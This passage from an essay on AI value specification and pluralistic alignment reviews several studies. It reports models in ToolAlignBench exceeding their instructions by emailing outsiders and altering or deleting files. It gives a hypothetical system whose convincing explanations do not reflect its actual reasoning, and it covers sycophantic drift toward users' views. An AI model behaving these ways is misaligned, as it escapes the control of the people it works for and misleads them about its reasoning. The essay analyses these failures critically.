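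The second premise needs more support, because options can be ranked even when their values have no common unit, as the famine and the bridges showed. A scale fails only if some options are on a par or incomparable, or if it is indeterminate which is better. That is plausible for the cathedral and the Mars mission, but not for most of an assistant's daily decisions. Spizzirri also says that no weighting of the values is correct, but even if so, some weightings are clearly wrong, such as one that ignores health.

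To support the third premise, Spizzirri imagines a system that learns to be "transparent" by explaining its reasoning clearly. Later it learns to write clear and convincing explanations that have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Its designers had not distinguished clear explanations from faithful ones, so their specification doesn't determine which kind it should give. The example is a good warning against narrow definitions, but people have always been able to give convincing false reasons for what they do, and a designer who had thought about this could have written "faithful" at the start. Spizzirri needs cases that nobody could have foreseen. There will probably be some, though it is hard to know how many.

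In the fourth premise, Spizzirri argues that addressing one of the three difficulties leaves the other two unsolved. Developers who collected new comparisons every month to keep up with a changing world would only gather more facts about what people choose, and people's values would still conflict. If developers gave the system several objectives to reflect plural values, facts about people's choices still wouldn't determine which objectives to include, and the objectives might change their meaning as the world changes. Spizzirri concedes that this doesn't rule out a fixed specification that succeeds.

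### Partial rankings and case-by-case judgement

A partial ranking seems to avoid the second premise. Spizzirri accepts that it represents plural values better than a single score does, but objects that the system must eventually act. To act, the system has to use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, and asking every time is impractical.

The objection to picking arbitrarily is weak. If the cathedral and the Mars mission are on a par, a system that picks either has not chosen a worse option, and Sen asks no more than that of a person. The scale on which AI systems work is more worrying. If a million towns ask the same assistant whether to spend a bequest on an observatory or a concert hall, and the two are on a par, always picking the observatory may not be wrong in any one town but could still leave the country with very few concert halls. It would be better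 for the assistant to present both options, or at least to vary its choice.

Some proposals would give the system rules for resolving conflicts, such as putting safety before convenience. Spizzirri answers that these rules also express values, and that people disagree about them. That is true, but people who disagree about particular cases often agree on a rule for settling them, as when they accept the result of an election.

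Spizzirri prefers a system that resolves conflicts between values case by case, without a permanent weighting, and keeps revising its understanding of its values through contact with people. A thoughtful person handles plural values in roughly the same way. But such a system lacks the safety of a fixed target, and Spizzirri admits that its values could drift or be manipulated. Spizzirri thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools under human supervision.

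Case-by-case judgement is useful only if it responds to the details of the case. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested whether nine leading models do this, without assuming any correct answers. They put each model in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and discovers a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review before intervening. They wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained leak to one that would poison a nearby school. In some versions they removed the dilemma by having everyone involved want the same thing. They ran each model 10,500 times.

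No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios. Rewording a scenario while keeping the stakes the same changed how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points. A person who nearly always stopped a leak when it was described one way, and almost never when the same leak was described another way, would not be exercising judgement.

One of the researchers' four measures is questionable because it treats a model's acting in about half of the runs as a fault. Their scenarios are supposed to have two defensible options, and if those options are on a par, choosing between them at random is permissible. It may still be unwise, since people who rely on a system need to know what it will do. The complaint about wording doesn't depend on this measure.

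### Written principles

Developers also write down principles for their models. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. In these documents, both companies generally prefer that a model give balanced answers on contested political questions rather than push its own opinion.

Spizzirri thinks that principles such as "be helpful and harmless" state a conflict without resolving it. A model has to learn from its training which principle comes first, so the weighting ends up inside the model, where even its designers can't read it. This criticism is fair for a short list. A longer document can include reasons and worked examples, much as courts build up precedents, but a model must still apply it to cases that its writers did not discuss.

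The results can vary widely from one model to another. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *ToolAlignBench*, told twelve models to summarise and log a company's internal documents. Half of the 128 scenarios contained evidence of wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicines. The models could also email people outside the company and export, alter or delete files, although none of this was part of the task. GPT-5-mini overstepped its instructions in 0.3 per cent of runs, while four open-source models with their safety training intact did so in more than 40 per cent. The paper's figures for the same model are sometimes inconsistent, but the discrepancies are much smaller than this gap.

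These were mostly small models, and the figures combine very different actions. A conscientious employee might write to a medicines regulator about a danger to patients, but hardly anyone would defend deleting the evidence. Keluskar and colleagues argue that an organisation should be able to predict what its system will do, and a written principle in favour of public welfare would not have made that possible. They don't say which value should take priority.

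The public can help write the principles, as participants did in the interviews about ChatGPT and abortion. But even if people agree on a principle, developers would still need to test how a model applies it.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ, without assuming one agreed set. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms:

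- *Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism* means adapting to a chosen viewpoint.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population would give it.

Suppose again that 60 per cent of a town's people want an observatory and 40 per cent want a concert hall. An Overton-pluralistic assistant would set out the case for each. A steerable one would recommend the hall if somebody asked it to answer as a musician. A distributional one would recommend the observatory in about 60 conversations out of 100.

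Overton pluralism, in which an assistant presents the range of reasonable answers, suits a council that is still making up its mind. However, the developers have to decide which answers are reasonable. If they include everything the public accepts, the assistant will repeat the public's mistakes. In Sparta, for example, it would have presented several ways to run a military state as reasonable. If they include only answers supported by good reasons, they need a standard for judging reasons, for example to decide whether a beer-mat museum belongs on the council's list.

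Steerable pluralism respects people's right to start from their own values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personal assistants that adapt to one user as an example. Such an assistant would serve trivial goals as faithfully as worthwhile ones. Developers also have to determine what a chosen viewpoint implies, and musicians, for example, disagree among themselves. Developers who train the assistant on comparisons by a hundred musicians are still combining a hundred opinions into one score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that pluralistic methods change whose preferences developers combine, but don't by themselves fix the flaws in the voting rule used to combine them.

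Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results, but it is a strange way to give advice, because each person gets a single answer chosen by chance. If 5 per cent of a population believed that a harmless mole needed surgery, an assistant that matched the population would tell one in twenty patients with such a mole to have it removed.

Researchers have started to compare ways of building such systems. One method, Modular Pluralism, combines a general language model with smaller models that represent different communities. *VITAL* (2025), a set of test questions about health, compared it with instructing an ordinary model to reflect different values, and found that the instruction covered the range of views better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. Tests like these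 measure how many of the expected views an answer includes, so they take the list of reasonable views as given.

### Keeping disagreement visible

An assistant could do well on tests of all three forms and still tell everyone what they want to hear. Suppose Joan says she favours a cathedral and it praises cathedrals, while Martin says he favours the Mars mission and it praises space travel. A researcher who looked at both conversations would find a healthy variety of opinions, even though neither Joan nor Martin had met an opposing view.

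In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) criticise the whole approach because people encounter one conversation, not the average of a million, and in that conversation the assistant tends to be sycophantic. They think that in each conversation a pluralistic assistant should admit when its view is one of several reasonable ones and point out conflicts between values instead of smoothing them over. It should also practise what they call "repair", which means changing its position when the user gives it a reason, but not because the user repeats herself or gets annoyed.

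The researchers tested a measure of repair on two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with samples of 198 and 100 respectively. Both models tended to move towards the user's opinion on contested questions, rarely with good grounds. The researchers describe this as a small illustration, and both models are now old. Their argument doesn't depend much on these results, because an assistant could clearly express diverse views on average while still flattering the user in every conversation.

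Users don't always want an assistant to point out disagreement. Someone who asks for help with a funeral reading doesn't want to hear the case against religion, and a user who has already thought about an objection may find it patronising to hear it again. An assistant needs some sense of when the person asking considers a question open.

The approach would suit Nora, who has given up almost everything else to lower her cholesterol. An assistant could tell her that many people would think this too narrow a way to spend her retirement, and explain why. If she insisted without giving a reason, it would still help her, but it wouldn't pretend to have changed its mind. If she replied that her brother died of a heart attack at 58 and that she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, it should change its view of the project, at least in part. To do that, it has to recognise that these are better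 reasons than wanting a record score on her next blood test. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about what counts as a principled reason, and that whoever designs the test builds in an answer.
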